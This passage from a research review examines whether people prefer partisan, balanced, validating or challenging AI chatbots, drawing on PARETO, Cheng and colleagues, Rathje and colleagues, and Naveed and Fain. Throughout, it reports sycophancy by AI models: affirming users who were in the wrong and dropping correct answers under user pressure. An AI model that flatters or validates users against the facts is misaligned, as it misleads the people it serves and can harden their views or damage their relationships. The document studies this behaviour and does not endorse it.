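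The effect of habit is harder to isolate. In the experiment by Heseltine and colleagues, 71% of participants returned to a system they had previously preferred, compared with the 25% expected from random choice among four systems. The figures used in Törnberg and colleagues' simulation imply a rate of about 77% when people could see the systems' names and 65% when they could not. Familiar brands therefore seem to add about 12 points, but most people returned to the same system even without seeing the names. They may have done so out of habit or because the system had given them good answers. Törnberg and colleagues warn that repeat choice combines these two reasons with brand loyalty and political fit. They also do not break down the partisan gaps by whether people saw the names, so their results do not show how much of the division depends on reputation.

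Political fit and perceived quality are the hardest to separate, because people tend to find agreeable answers more convincing. *In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo?* reports three online studies of political conversations with ChatGPT. In one, 970 people reacted to answers that supported their view, opposed it or gave a balanced account, and they rated the opposing answers least credible. Someone who judges accuracy this way can try to pick the most accurate system and still choose the one that agrees with them. This may be why the partisan gap persisted when Heseltine and colleagues paid for accuracy.

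### Congenial AI and neutral AI

None of these experiments asked people to choose between an AI that agreed with them and a neutral one that was otherwise the same. Heseltine and colleagues used commercial systems, and He and colleagues built two fact-checkers that were both slanted. The requests on X are closer to such a test, since He and colleagues describe Perplexity as more neutral than Grok. If that description is right, Republicans chose a bot with a conservative reputation over a fairly neutral one. Democrats had no equally prominent left-wing bot to choose, so their use of Perplexity may show a preference for neutrality or just a dislike of Musk.

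Some hope that people who distrust the other side's media will accept AI as a neutral source. Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, tested this with a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of each option to measure how each one affects people's choices. In September 2024, they showed 2,011 Americans pairs of invented social media posts attributed to Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or a fictitious outlet called "AI News", which supposedly published stories without human involvement. The researchers drew every outlet's headlines from one pool, but never gave Fox a pro-Democratic headline or MSNBC a pro-Republican one.

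Half the participants said which post in each pair was more trustworthy, and the other half said which they would rather read. A score of 50% means that a source made a post neither more nor less likely to be chosen.

| Source of the post | Chosen as more trustworthy | Chosen to read |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded outlet | 64% | 58% |
| "AI News" | 41% | 45% |
| Opposing outlet | 40% | 42% |

People rated "AI News" no better than the other party's outlet, and the small differences between the two could easily be due to chance. The result was similar for divisive topics, such as abortion, and for less divisive ones, such as infrastructure. Even people who generally trusted AI rated "AI News" as poorly as the other party's outlet.

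The AI label, rather than neutrality, seems to have put people off. They preferred CBS, which served as a neutral outlet, to "AI News", and they trusted neutral headlines about as much as headlines that favoured their own party. Naming a human author instead of an AI raised a post's chance of being chosen as trustworthy by 11 percentage points. When a like-minded outlet said that AI had written a story, people still trusted it more than other sources, but they were no longer more eager to read it.

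This finding may not apply to chatbots. "AI News" was an unknown outlet competing with famous ones, and people couldn't ask it questions. Many people who would avoid a news site written by AI are happy to ask ChatGPT about the same story. The experiment is also more than two years old, and fewer people were used to getting information from AI then.

The three ChatGPT studies are closer to ordinary use and avoid the problem of brand, because everyone used the same system. In the first, two groups of 508 and 533 people wrote their own prompts. The researchers found only limited signs that people asked for information that supported their views, and no sign that they avoided opposing information. In the last, 495 people saw previews of ChatGPT's arguments and selected more that agreed with them than disagreed. The preference for agreement was clearer when people chose from labelled options than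 when they wrote their own prompts. This suggests that a menu of openly political chatbots could produce more selective exposure than a single general one.

Opposing answers also made people in the middle study more likely to look for information that supported their own side. A chatbot that argues against its users may therefore lead some of them to seek reassurance elsewhere. These studies don't show whether people prefer answers that agree with them to balanced ones, because the study that let people choose arguments offered only supporting and opposing ones.

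Törnberg and colleagues trained copies of the same model on simulated feedback from mostly Democratic or mostly Republican audiences. They propose a cleaner experiment in which people choose between these copies without knowing which is which. This would remove the influence of brand and past habit and keep differences in quality small. A third copy, trained on feedback from both parties, could serve as the neutral option, but researchers would first have to check that people on both sides saw it as neutral.

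## Do people approve of balanced answers as much as answers on their side?

Researchers who want to offer people a neutral AI as one of the choices must first decide what counts as neutral. Stray and colleagues let people on both sides of an issue decide, and collected their ratings in a dataset called PARETO. On average, people approved of balanced answers almost as much as they approved of arguments for their own side. A neutral AI might therefore satisfy most partisans, though even a small drop in approval could lead some of them to choose a rival that agrees with them more.

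### The PARETO study

The researchers chose 20 disputed US issues that depend on values, such as abortion, gun control and a $15 federal minimum wage. For each issue they collected ten questions, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly slanted towards one side. Five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick) answered every question in their default manner, in about 150 words. GPT-5.4 then wrote three more answers to each question: an argument for each side, and a balanced answer that gave the two sides equal space and ended with the trade-offs. There were 1,600 answers in all.

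The 7,434 US participants each stated their position on four issues and read one answer about each issue, without knowing which model wrote it or what instructions the model had. They then rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I approve of this AI response". On the study's scale from 0 to 1, agreement counts as 0.75.

They grouped people by their position on the issue rather than by party. A Democrat who supports the death penalty, for example, counts as conservative on that issue. Most participants held a mix of liberal and conservative positions.

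| Type of answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced answer | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

### Maximum equal approval

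Stray and colleagues define neutrality in two steps, because an answer that both sides dislike equally treats them alike but helps nobody. They first discard any answer if another wins at least as much approval from both sides and more from at least one. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, where raising one side's approval always lowers the other's. They then pick the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval, which they call the point of maximum equal approval.

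In symbols, let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the approval that answer y to question x receives from each side. The Pareto frontier is

P(x) = {y : no answer y′ has s₁(x, y′) ≥ s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y′) ≥ s₂(x, y), with at least one of the two strictly greater}

and the neutral answer is

y* = the y in P(x) that minimizes |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

The averages in the table show why the definition needs both steps. Grok's default answers have a gap of only 0.01, but they are not on the frontier because the balanced answers score 0.08 higher with both sides. GPT's default answers are on the frontier because no other type does at least as well with both sides, but their gap is 0.12. Only the balanced answers are on the frontier and have a tiny gap.

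When the researchers made this calculation separately for each issue, the balanced answer was on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues and was the point of maximum equal approval for 12. No other type of answer was that point for more than three issues. The researchers compared only eight types, so a better-written answer might win more approval from both sides.

### How much approval balance costs

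Conservatives and liberals both approve of a balanced answer about 8% less than an argument for their own side. Approval falls from 0.74 to 0.68 among conservatives and from 0.75 to 0.69 among liberals. On the original five-point scale, each drop of 0.06 is roughly a quarter of the step from "agree" to "neither agree nor disagree". People's agreement that the answer was fair falls by no more than 2%.

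The gap in approval was much larger on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the conservative one. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower for the balanced answer than for the liberal one. Stray and colleagues attribute these gaps to people objecting to the other side being included at all. One participant wrote of a balanced answer on school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

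A developer deciding whether to make a chatbot more balanced would compare balanced answers with the chatbot's current default answers, rather than with partisan ones. Replacing GPT's default answers with balanced ones would raise approval by 0.08 among conservatives and lower it by 0.03 among liberals.

The 8% may understate how much people would give up by leaving an AI that agreed with them. The partisan answers were short arguments that stated one side's case as fact in reply to a stranger's question. Sometimes the stranger was on the opposite side from the participant, so the "congenial" answer contradicted the person who had asked. A chatbot that knew the reader's views and praised their reasoning might score well above 0.75. But some people may have found the one-sided arguments crude, and a sycophantic chatbot could annoy them even more.

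### What Americans see as slanted

Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer ran the survey in which Americans judged Grok's answers the most left-wing. In an earlier round, 10,007 participants each made 18 judgments of answers by 24 models to 30 political questions, for a total of 180,126 judgments. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, participants compared the answers in pairs without knowing which models had written them.

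Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which people could barely tell from neutral. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reports that people thought OpenAI's o3 leaned towards the Democrats on 27 topics and towards neither party on three. They thought Gemini 2.5 Pro leaned towards the Democrats on six, towards the Republicans on three and towards neither on 21. Both companies have since replaced these models.

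The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. Without that instruction, an Alibaba model asked about the death penalty argued for abolition and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. A Google model told to be neutral gave strong arguments for both sides and acknowledged the uncertainty. The instruction reduced the left-leaning slant that people perceived, especially among Republicans. People also rated the neutral answers higher in quality, trusted them more and were more willing to consider using the model, though this willingness rose only modestly among Republicans.

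This evidence that people like neutrality is weaker than it appears, because the neutral answers replaced ones that leaned left. The new answers were both more balanced and closer to Republicans' own views, and either could explain why Republicans liked them. In PARETO, conservatives also gain most when a balanced answer replaces GPT's default.

Hall draws a stronger conclusion in *AI's Political Architecture*. Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated answers scored as unslanted much higher in quality than slanted ones, including those slanted towards their own party. Yet in PARETO, people approved most of arguments for their own side. One possible reason for the difference is that Hall and colleagues relied on participants to say which answers were slanted, and people may be less likely to see slant in an answer they like. Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by building the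 slant into the answers. The studies also asked participants different questions, and people may consider a balanced answer better made, or just as fair, and still enjoy the partisan one more.

### Balanced news for conspiracy believers

Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, tested balanced news on people they expected to reject it. Their chatbot, Infobot, offered eight headlines about climate change. Four were mainstream, and the other four ranged from criticism of climate alarmism to claims of a secret agenda. Participants chose at least four articles and read a summary of each.

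The first study compared 84 Americans who strongly believed in conspiracy theories in general with 93 who did not. On a seven-point scale, the believers' trust in the chatbot averaged 5.48, against 4.39 for the others. But the two groups were about equally likely to accept that humans cause global warming, so the mainstream articles may not have challenged the believers. The second study therefore selected people by their views on climate conspiracies. The 23 believers again trusted the chatbot more than the 35 non-believers did (5.54 against 4.54).

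Neither study compared Infobot with a one-sided chatbot, so the believers may have trusted it for reasons unrelated to balance. The instructions also told participants that such chatbots offer a balanced selection. Approval did not guarantee equal attention. In the first study, believers chose mainstream articles about as often as other participants did but spent less time on three of the four. They also spent less time on one of the alternative articles, so they were not simply avoiding the other side.

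Equal space favored the believers more than the others. For someone who thinks the mainstream media ignore their views, a chatbot that devotes half its headlines to those views is a shift toward their side. Dubey warned in an interview for *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) that scientists do not seriously dispute climate change, and that presenting the two sides as equals could legitimize misinformation.

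Stray and colleagues expect that, under maximum equal approval, people will object to misleading arguments and so push neutral answers towards accuracy. They have not tested this. Infobot gave half its space to articles that rejected or played down the scientific consensus, yet even the non-believers' average trust was above the midpoint of the scale, so people's objections to false balance may be too weak to correct it.

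### Would people choose the balanced system?

The partisan argument's lead in PARETO was small but consistent. Of the eight types of answer, conservatives gave the conservative argument their highest approval on 17 of the 20 issues, and liberals gave the liberal argument theirs on 14. Each group gave the balanced answer its highest approval on only one issue.

We cannot tell from an average loss of 0.06 how many people would switch to a system that takes their side. If everyone liked the partisan answer better by 0.06, all of them might choose that system over an otherwise identical balanced one. If a fifth of people liked it better by 0.30 and the rest were indifferent, only that fifth would have a reason to switch. PARETO cannot distinguish these cases because each person read only one answer per issue.

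Participants rated whether they would use the AI again, and those ratings closely followed their approval. Stray and colleagues take this as a sign that a neutral system could succeed commercially. But participants were only stating an intention, and they agreed less that they would use the AI again than they did with most of the statements about the answer itself.

Which AI system people choose also depends on much besides politics. Democrats and Republicans differ in the systems they choose, but many return to a familiar one even when they cannot see its name. Someone who uses a chatbot mainly for work may put up with a balanced answer about abortion, but someone who often asks about abortion, or cares deeply about it, may judge the whole system by that answer. The issues with the largest losses could therefore matter more to a company than the average loss.

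### Neutrality as a target for developers and government

AI companies have made neutrality a goal without waiting for evidence on what users would choose. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its GPT-5 models showed 30% less political bias than their predecessors. The GPT-5 models were close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted questions but moderately biased on emotionally charged ones. The PARETO participants also approved less of answers to charged questions.

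Two of OpenAI's five measures of bias concern how the model treats the user's own opinion. One penalizes dismissing the user's viewpoint and the other penalizes amplifying or mirroring the user's tone, according to MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group that disputes OpenAI's results. A model that agreed with everyone would avoid the first fault but often commit the second.

Anthropic has its own test of "even-handedness" and has published the code. It reported Claude Opus 4.5's scores for even-handedness, acknowledging opposing perspectives and refusing to answer. Hall praises both companies' methods but objects that each relies on its own models to judge bias. His research with Westwood and Grimmer found that AI judges' ratings of slant often differ from the public's. A company could therefore improve its score without its users noticing any difference.

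The US government has also put pressure on AI companies. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires government contractors to supply ideologically neutral AI. The order covers only the AI that the government uses, but companies often sell the same models to the public. That October, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that it was still unclear how companies could comply. Hall similarly complained that the administration had not explained how to define or measure bias.

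By June 2026, the order had not made all models neutral. The Washington Post test found GPT-5.5's answers mostly one-sided, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers, according to The Decoder. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias* disputes the test because it limited answers to 30 words. A model that would normally give both sides may have had to pick one to fit that limit. But PARETO allowed about 150 words, and four of its five models still won more approval from the liberal side by default.

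### Why full neutrality is impossible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* argues that no amount of better testing would produce a perfectly neutral model, because any answer to a political question takes some position. A moderate view is as much a position as a left-wing or right-wing one, and even a commitment to neutrality favours particular values, such as tolerance and civility. Silence isn't neutral either, because it tends to help whichever side is already stronger.

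No one could confirm that a model was neutral, either. Neutrality might depend on an answer's effects, which are too uncertain to measure fully, or on the developer's intentions, which outsiders cannot observe. Models learn from text and ratings that reflect people's biases, and their answers vary by chance, so a model that was neutral on average could still be slanted in a particular conversation.

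These arguments rule out perfect neutrality, but some answers can still be less biased than others. According to the position paper itself, neutrality comes in degrees and is worth pursuing. Maximum equal approval does not require anyone to locate the political centre, but someone must still decide which sides count. Stray and colleagues chose two sides for each issue by hand. For future work, they suggest that if an answer has room for k sides, any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population should have its view represented. With room for four sides, a view shared by a quarter of the public would qualify, whether or not it was well founded.

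The position paper also considers neutrality across a whole system or market. A single system could give everyone the same answer regardless of what it knows about them, or it could match each user with a model that shares their bias. The paper calls the second option reflective neutrality, because it treats all political groups alike by giving each one AI that suits its views. A market could also be neutral by offering many models that lean in different directions.

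Stray and colleagues prefer having some widely used systems that both sides trust to having separate ones that only one side trusts. Hall sees merit in a choice of models because no single company would then dictate values to everyone, but worries that people would hear only what they already believe. The paper formally measures diversity by how much answers to the same question vary between models. A market could score highly even if every user consulted only the model that agreed with them.

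## Chatbots that validate compared with chatbots that challenge

Participants in PARETO read one short answer per issue, written in reply to a stranger. Agreement may matter more to people talking to a chatbot about their own opinions or quarrels. In the best-known experiments on such conversations, people preferred a validating chatbot, but most of these compared it with a challenging one. Someone can dislike being argued with and still be happy with a chatbot that takes no side.

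### Conversations about politics

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people in total. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 people in the United States rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and then rated both again. One group discussed gun control with a validating chatbot, which was told to affirm their perspective, and another with a chatbot told to question their beliefs and open them up to other perspectives. A third group used GPT-4o without special instructions, and a control group talked with it about owning dogs and cats.

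The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and changed the topics to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. People consistently preferred the validating chatbots to the challenging ones and chose to interact with them. None of the chatbots had instructions to give balanced answers, so the experiments do not show how people would have responded to one that did.

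The conversations also changed people's attitudes. Attitude extremity is how far a person's stated view lies from the midpoint of the scale. According to *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025), the validating chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group, who had talked about pets. This comparison does not measure how far anyone moved from their own earlier view.

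These shifts are small. If a point of extremity equals a point on a scale from 0 to 100, a supporter of gun control who would otherwise end at 75 would end at about 78 after the validating chatbot and about 73 after the challenging one. The gap between the two chatbots is about 5 points, nearly twice the effect of validation alone. Without a control group, researchers could easily attribute the whole gap to sycophancy.

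The average fall after a challenge may also hide rises among some people. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) had 336 people talk to chatbots that tried to persuade them by appealing to political values. Moderates who were open to other people's arguments seemed easier to convince, while people with more extreme views sometimes became entrenched when the chatbot disagreed. Because that analysis was exploratory, it is only a reason to interpret the average cautiously.

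### One-sided facts and validation

In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated the effect of validation from the effect of giving facts. Some of the validating and challenging chatbots gave facts to support their side, and the others only affirmed or disagreed. Among the chatbots that gave facts, the validating one left people with more extreme views than the challenging one did. Among those that gave no facts, the extremity of people's views did not differ. People's enjoyment depended on whether the chatbot validated them rather than on whether it gave facts.

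So people enjoyed one part of the conversation, but a different part changed their attitudes. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Its participants read about ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates. The information favoured or opposed the system, and the tone was either neutral or highly sycophantic. The slant of the information strongly affected people's attitudes, while sycophancy had a smaller effect.

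A chatbot that affirms its users while giving them facts from both sides might therefore preserve most of their enjoyment without hardening their views. Rathje and colleagues did not test this combination. Their validating chatbots gave either facts for the user's side or no facts. Some users might also stop feeling validated when the chatbot brought up the other side's best evidence.

People saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, although each chatbot argued for only one side. They may have noticed that the validating chatbots agreed with them and still considered them fair, since people who think their own view is correct will expect a fair source to share it.

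### Personal conflicts

Much of the dispute about gun control is about values, so it is hard to say which chatbot was wrong. Cheng and colleagues began with personal disputes that outsiders had already judged. The final version of their study, published in *Science* in March 2026, used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong. Eleven AI models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

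The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas adapted from such posts and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the readers' verdict. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a validating or a disapproving chatbot. The table gives the estimated effect of validation, compared with disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

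| Participants' rating | Imagined dilemma, tone also varied | Imagined dilemma, stated author also varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

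Repairing the relationship meant apologizing, taking the initiative to improve things or changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and half of those who had received validation apologized or admitted fault in what they wrote, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval.

Validation changed people's view of the dispute more than it changed their opinion of the adviser. In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues found that validation raised the rated quality of the replies by 9%, or 0.46 points. This implies that people still gave the disapproving chatbot about 5 out of 7, so they did not reject criticism.

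The GPT-4o campaign left open whether people like agreement or only a warm manner, and one of the imagined-dilemma experiments helps answer this. Half the validating replies and half the others had a warm, human-like style, while the rest had a plain, machine-like one. On average, style did not significantly affect how people rated the replies or judged the dispute, but validation affected both. This makes it less likely that warmth alone explains the appeal of agreeable AI. However, each participant read only one reply, about someone else's quarrel, and a reply that takes your side may feel kind even when its style is plain.

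Another experiment varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written the reply. They trusted the supposed human more, but validation influenced their judgement just as much when they thought it came from an AI.

The live chats are harder to interpret because Cheng and colleagues told the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and wrong. No outsiders had judged these real conflicts, and some of the people it criticized had presumably behaved well. The one-point difference in how much people felt they were in the right could come from false reassurance by the validating chatbot, undeserved criticism by the other, or both.

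The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot. They found that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval, so a chatbot whose replies don't address who was at fault may reassure people more than its designers intend.

### What a neutral chatbot scored

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues compared validating, neutral and challenging chatbots in the last of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In that study, 500 people each described a personal situation they wanted advice on, then had a three-turn conversation with each chatbot, in random order. The chatbots were labelled only Models A, B and C.

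When asked which chatbot they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% of people chose the validating one. The reported test statistic implies that 125 people chose one of the other chatbots and 102 chose the third. The validating chatbot was therefore more than twice as popular as either alternative, so people were not choosing it only to avoid being challenged.

People who picked the validating chatbot were more likely than those who picked the challenging one to say that their choice had understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

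Ratings from an earlier study in the series are consistent with these reasons. Ibrahim and colleagues had 391 people discuss a personal situation with either the validating or the neutral chatbot and then rate the support they received.

| Type of support | Validating chatbot's lead over the neutral one |
|---|---|
| Recognition of the person's strengths | 0.73 SD |
| Understanding and care | 0.54 SD |
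| Confidence and clarity about what to do next | 0.39 SD |
| Practical advice and new perspectives | 0.07 SD |

The last gap is small enough to be due to chance. People found the neutral chatbot about as informative as the validating one, but less comforting.

The way the researchers built the neutral chatbot may have contributed to that. GPT-4o tends to agree with users, so they had it write a reply and then used a second step to remove any validating or affirming language. If that step also removed sympathetic remarks that don't take sides, such as saying that a quarrel sounds painful, some people may have chosen the validating chatbot for its sympathy rather than its agreement.

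A longer study of 1,364 people tested whether the appeal of validation wears off. One group had no chatbot, and the others had up to 12 conversations over three weeks with a validating, neutral or challenging chatbot about personal matters such as relationships, careers and habits. Those with the validating chatbot consistently felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than those with the other chatbots. Their sense of being understood grew over the three weeks, which counts against the idea that people soon tire of agreement. They might still tire of praise as crude as GPT-4o's in April 2025.

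People clearly liked the validating chatbot more than the neutral one, but its effects on their judgement were much weaker when compared with the neutral chatbot than with the challenging one. Over the three weeks, people with the validating chatbot felt more certain of their perspectives than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those with the neutral one. They also did not come to rate themselves more highly against the average person than the neutral group did. Rathje and colleagues, by contrast, had found that validating chatbots inflated people's opinion of their own intelligence, empathy and other qualities.

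In a separate study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues also found that a single validating conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, about being in the right and making amends, so the results do not directly conflict. But they suggest that some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from the criticism in the comparison group. People may also have taken the neutral replies as approval, which would have given the neutral chatbot some of the same effects as the validating one.

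### How ordinary chatbots compare

Few people instruct their chatbot to validate or challenge them. The Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart (2026) in which 438 people chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots: a validating one, a challenging one or, for comparison, a popular model in its default state. (This Hall is not the political economist Andrew Hall.)

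People who used the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who used the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer messages that developed their ideas further. People liked and enjoyed the default model about as much as the validating one, and they engaged with the problem to a similar degree.

Hall and Hart treat the longer, more detailed messages as a sign of deeper thinking. That may be right, but people also have to write more to defend themselves when a chatbot contradicts them. People can feel they have learned something when they haven't, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone later made a better decision.

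Other studies also find that default models tend to agree with users. The default model in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, for example, tended to agree with participants and flatter them in all 30 tasks. But a default chatbot can please people as much as a validating one without having the same effect on their views. Rathje and colleagues predicted that GPT-4o without special instructions would make people's attitudes more extreme, but their first experiment found no significant increase.

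### An accurate chatbot and its ratings

None of these experiments included a chatbot designed mainly to be accurate. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, built one from GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed this "objective" chatbot to judge claims on their merits, disagree when appropriate, and hold its position unless the user gave new evidence or a good reason to change it. They also told it to stay respectful and not to argue for the sake of arguing. They compared it with the default model and with mildly and strongly sycophantic versions.

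They first tested all four chatbots without human participants. One test used general-knowledge questions that didn't mention a user's opinion. Another used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and had a simulated user repeatedly press the model to change its answer. Then 200 people each discussed three proposals with one of the chatbots. The proposals were stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics.

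| Measure | Objective | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on general-knowledge questions | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Correct on TruthfulQA after pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Discussions after which the person's opinion was stronger | 19.0% | 28.3% | 28.0% | 26.4% |
| Discussions after which the person was less confident | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |

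The four chatbots were about equally accurate on plain factual questions. But when a user insisted on a wrong answer, the objective chatbot usually kept to the right one, while the strongly sycophantic chatbot nearly always agreed with the user.

People nevertheless liked the objective chatbot least. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.78 points lower than the default model for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Its average ratings were still between 3.6 and 3.8, well above the midpoint. The two sycophantic versions did not score measurably higher than the default.

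Naveed and Fain call this the accuracy-approval gap, but they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. The people who rated the chatbots had discussed proposals that have no correct answer, and had not seen the objective chatbot defend a fact they disputed. Their low ratings of it may reflect how it disagreed with them. After talking to it, people moved about a third of a point further towards opposing the proposals than those who used the default model. This suggests it often argued against the proposals, so people who supported them may have felt challenged by it.

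Another 198 people drafted emails, such as a complaint about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from one of the four chatbots. People with the objective chatbot added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the default and 7 for the mildly sycophantic version. The quality of the final emails, as scored by an AI grader, did not differ significantly. Candid criticism should help with this kind of task, but the task may have been too easy for better feedback to matter.

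### Whether people prefer error

The study by Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic replies with replies expressing disapproval of what the person had done, which were neither balanced nor necessarily correct. Many readers nonetheless conclude from these experiments that people prefer flattery to the truth. Schneier (2026), in *AI Chatbots and Trust*, for instance, describes the study as showing that people trusted sycophantic responses more than "balanced" or "objective" ones.

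A chatbot that always challenges its users is more accurate than one that always agrees only if its users are usually wrong. If people are in the right in half of their quarrels, a chatbot that always takes their side will be correct half the time, and so will one that always blames them. In that case, someone who prefers the agreeable chatbot gives up no accuracy. The political chatbots in Rathje and colleagues' experiments raise the same problem, because a one-sided case against gun control is no closer to the truth than a one-sided case for it.

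The best evidence that people prefer inaccurate replies comes from the imagined dilemmas in the study by Cheng and colleagues. Participants rated the validating reply higher than the disapproving one, which matched the verdict of the forum's readers, but they didn't know that verdict. People who had received validation often called the AI "objective", "fair" or "honest", and those who saw it as more objective were more strongly influenced by its validation. They seem to have mistaken agreement for accuracy rather than knowingly preferred a false answer.

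Evidence that an agreeable chatbot makes mistakes could change people's choice if they prefer it because they believe it is accurate, but it won't if they want to hear that they are right whatever the facts. The raters in the study by Sharma and colleagues tended to prefer a correction that came with an explanation, but the misconceptions were not their own. No participant in the experiments on validating chatbots had to choose between a chatbot that endorsed their own factual mistake and one that corrected it equally kindly.

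## Does agreeable advice push people further apart?

Testing whether ordinary, agreeable AI advice drives people apart requires a comparison group that gets no advice. The economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann included such a group in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* and found that people who began on opposite sides ended up closer together after talking to a sycophantic chatbot. Two other teams use formal models to argue that sycophantic AI can make even rational people more confident in false beliefs. The models differ mainly in how the AI slants its advice and whether users account for the slant.

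### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 US adults ten decisions each, drawn at random from a set of 30. The tasks included dividing $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill, choosing how much of $3 to give a stranger, and rating a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. The researchers took the tasks from an earlier study, so they could not pick ones that suited a particular result.

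Before each decision, participants said which of two ways they were leaning, such as sending the stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". They either decided straight away or first talked for about three minutes with one of two chatbots, based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The standard chatbot was told to be friendly and concise. The more sycophantic one was also told to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Each conversation opened with a message to the chatbot, editable by the participant, that stated their leaning.

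For each task, the researchers measured the gap between the average choices of people who leaned "up" (towards giving more, for example) and those who leaned "down". The effect of a chatbot on divergence is

change in gap = (up − down, with chatbot) − (up − down, without chatbot)

Suppose that, without a chatbot, people who lean towards generosity give the stranger $2.00 on average and the others give $0.50. If the averages after a chat are $1.90 and $0.60, the gap has fallen from $1.50 to $1.30, so choices have converged. The results below are in standard deviations (SDs) of the choices made without a chatbot.

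### Slanted advice, closer choices

| | Standard chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of raising an argument if it supported the user's leaning | 29 percentage points | 59 percentage points |
| Share of arguments that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the gap between choices | −0.22 SD | −0.03 SD |

Without a chatbot, the two groups' choices were about 1.03 SD apart. With the standard chatbot, each group moved about 0.1 SD towards the other, closing about a fifth of the gap. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the groups hardly converged, but their choices were no further apart than without a chatbot.

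Sycophancy therefore works against convergence. The standard chatbot brought people closer together despite its slant, and an unslanted one might have brought them closer still, but the experiment did not include one. Extra sycophancy also left the two groups 0.12 SD further apart in how sure they were of which side was right, although their choices were no further apart.

The result was fairly consistent across tasks. Choices moved closer together in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the only divergence that was even borderline significant was in how much people would pay for coffee. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant differences between types of task, but some of these comparisons are imprecise. For moral tasks, such as giving to a stranger, the estimated convergence was about half the overall average and could easily be due to chance.

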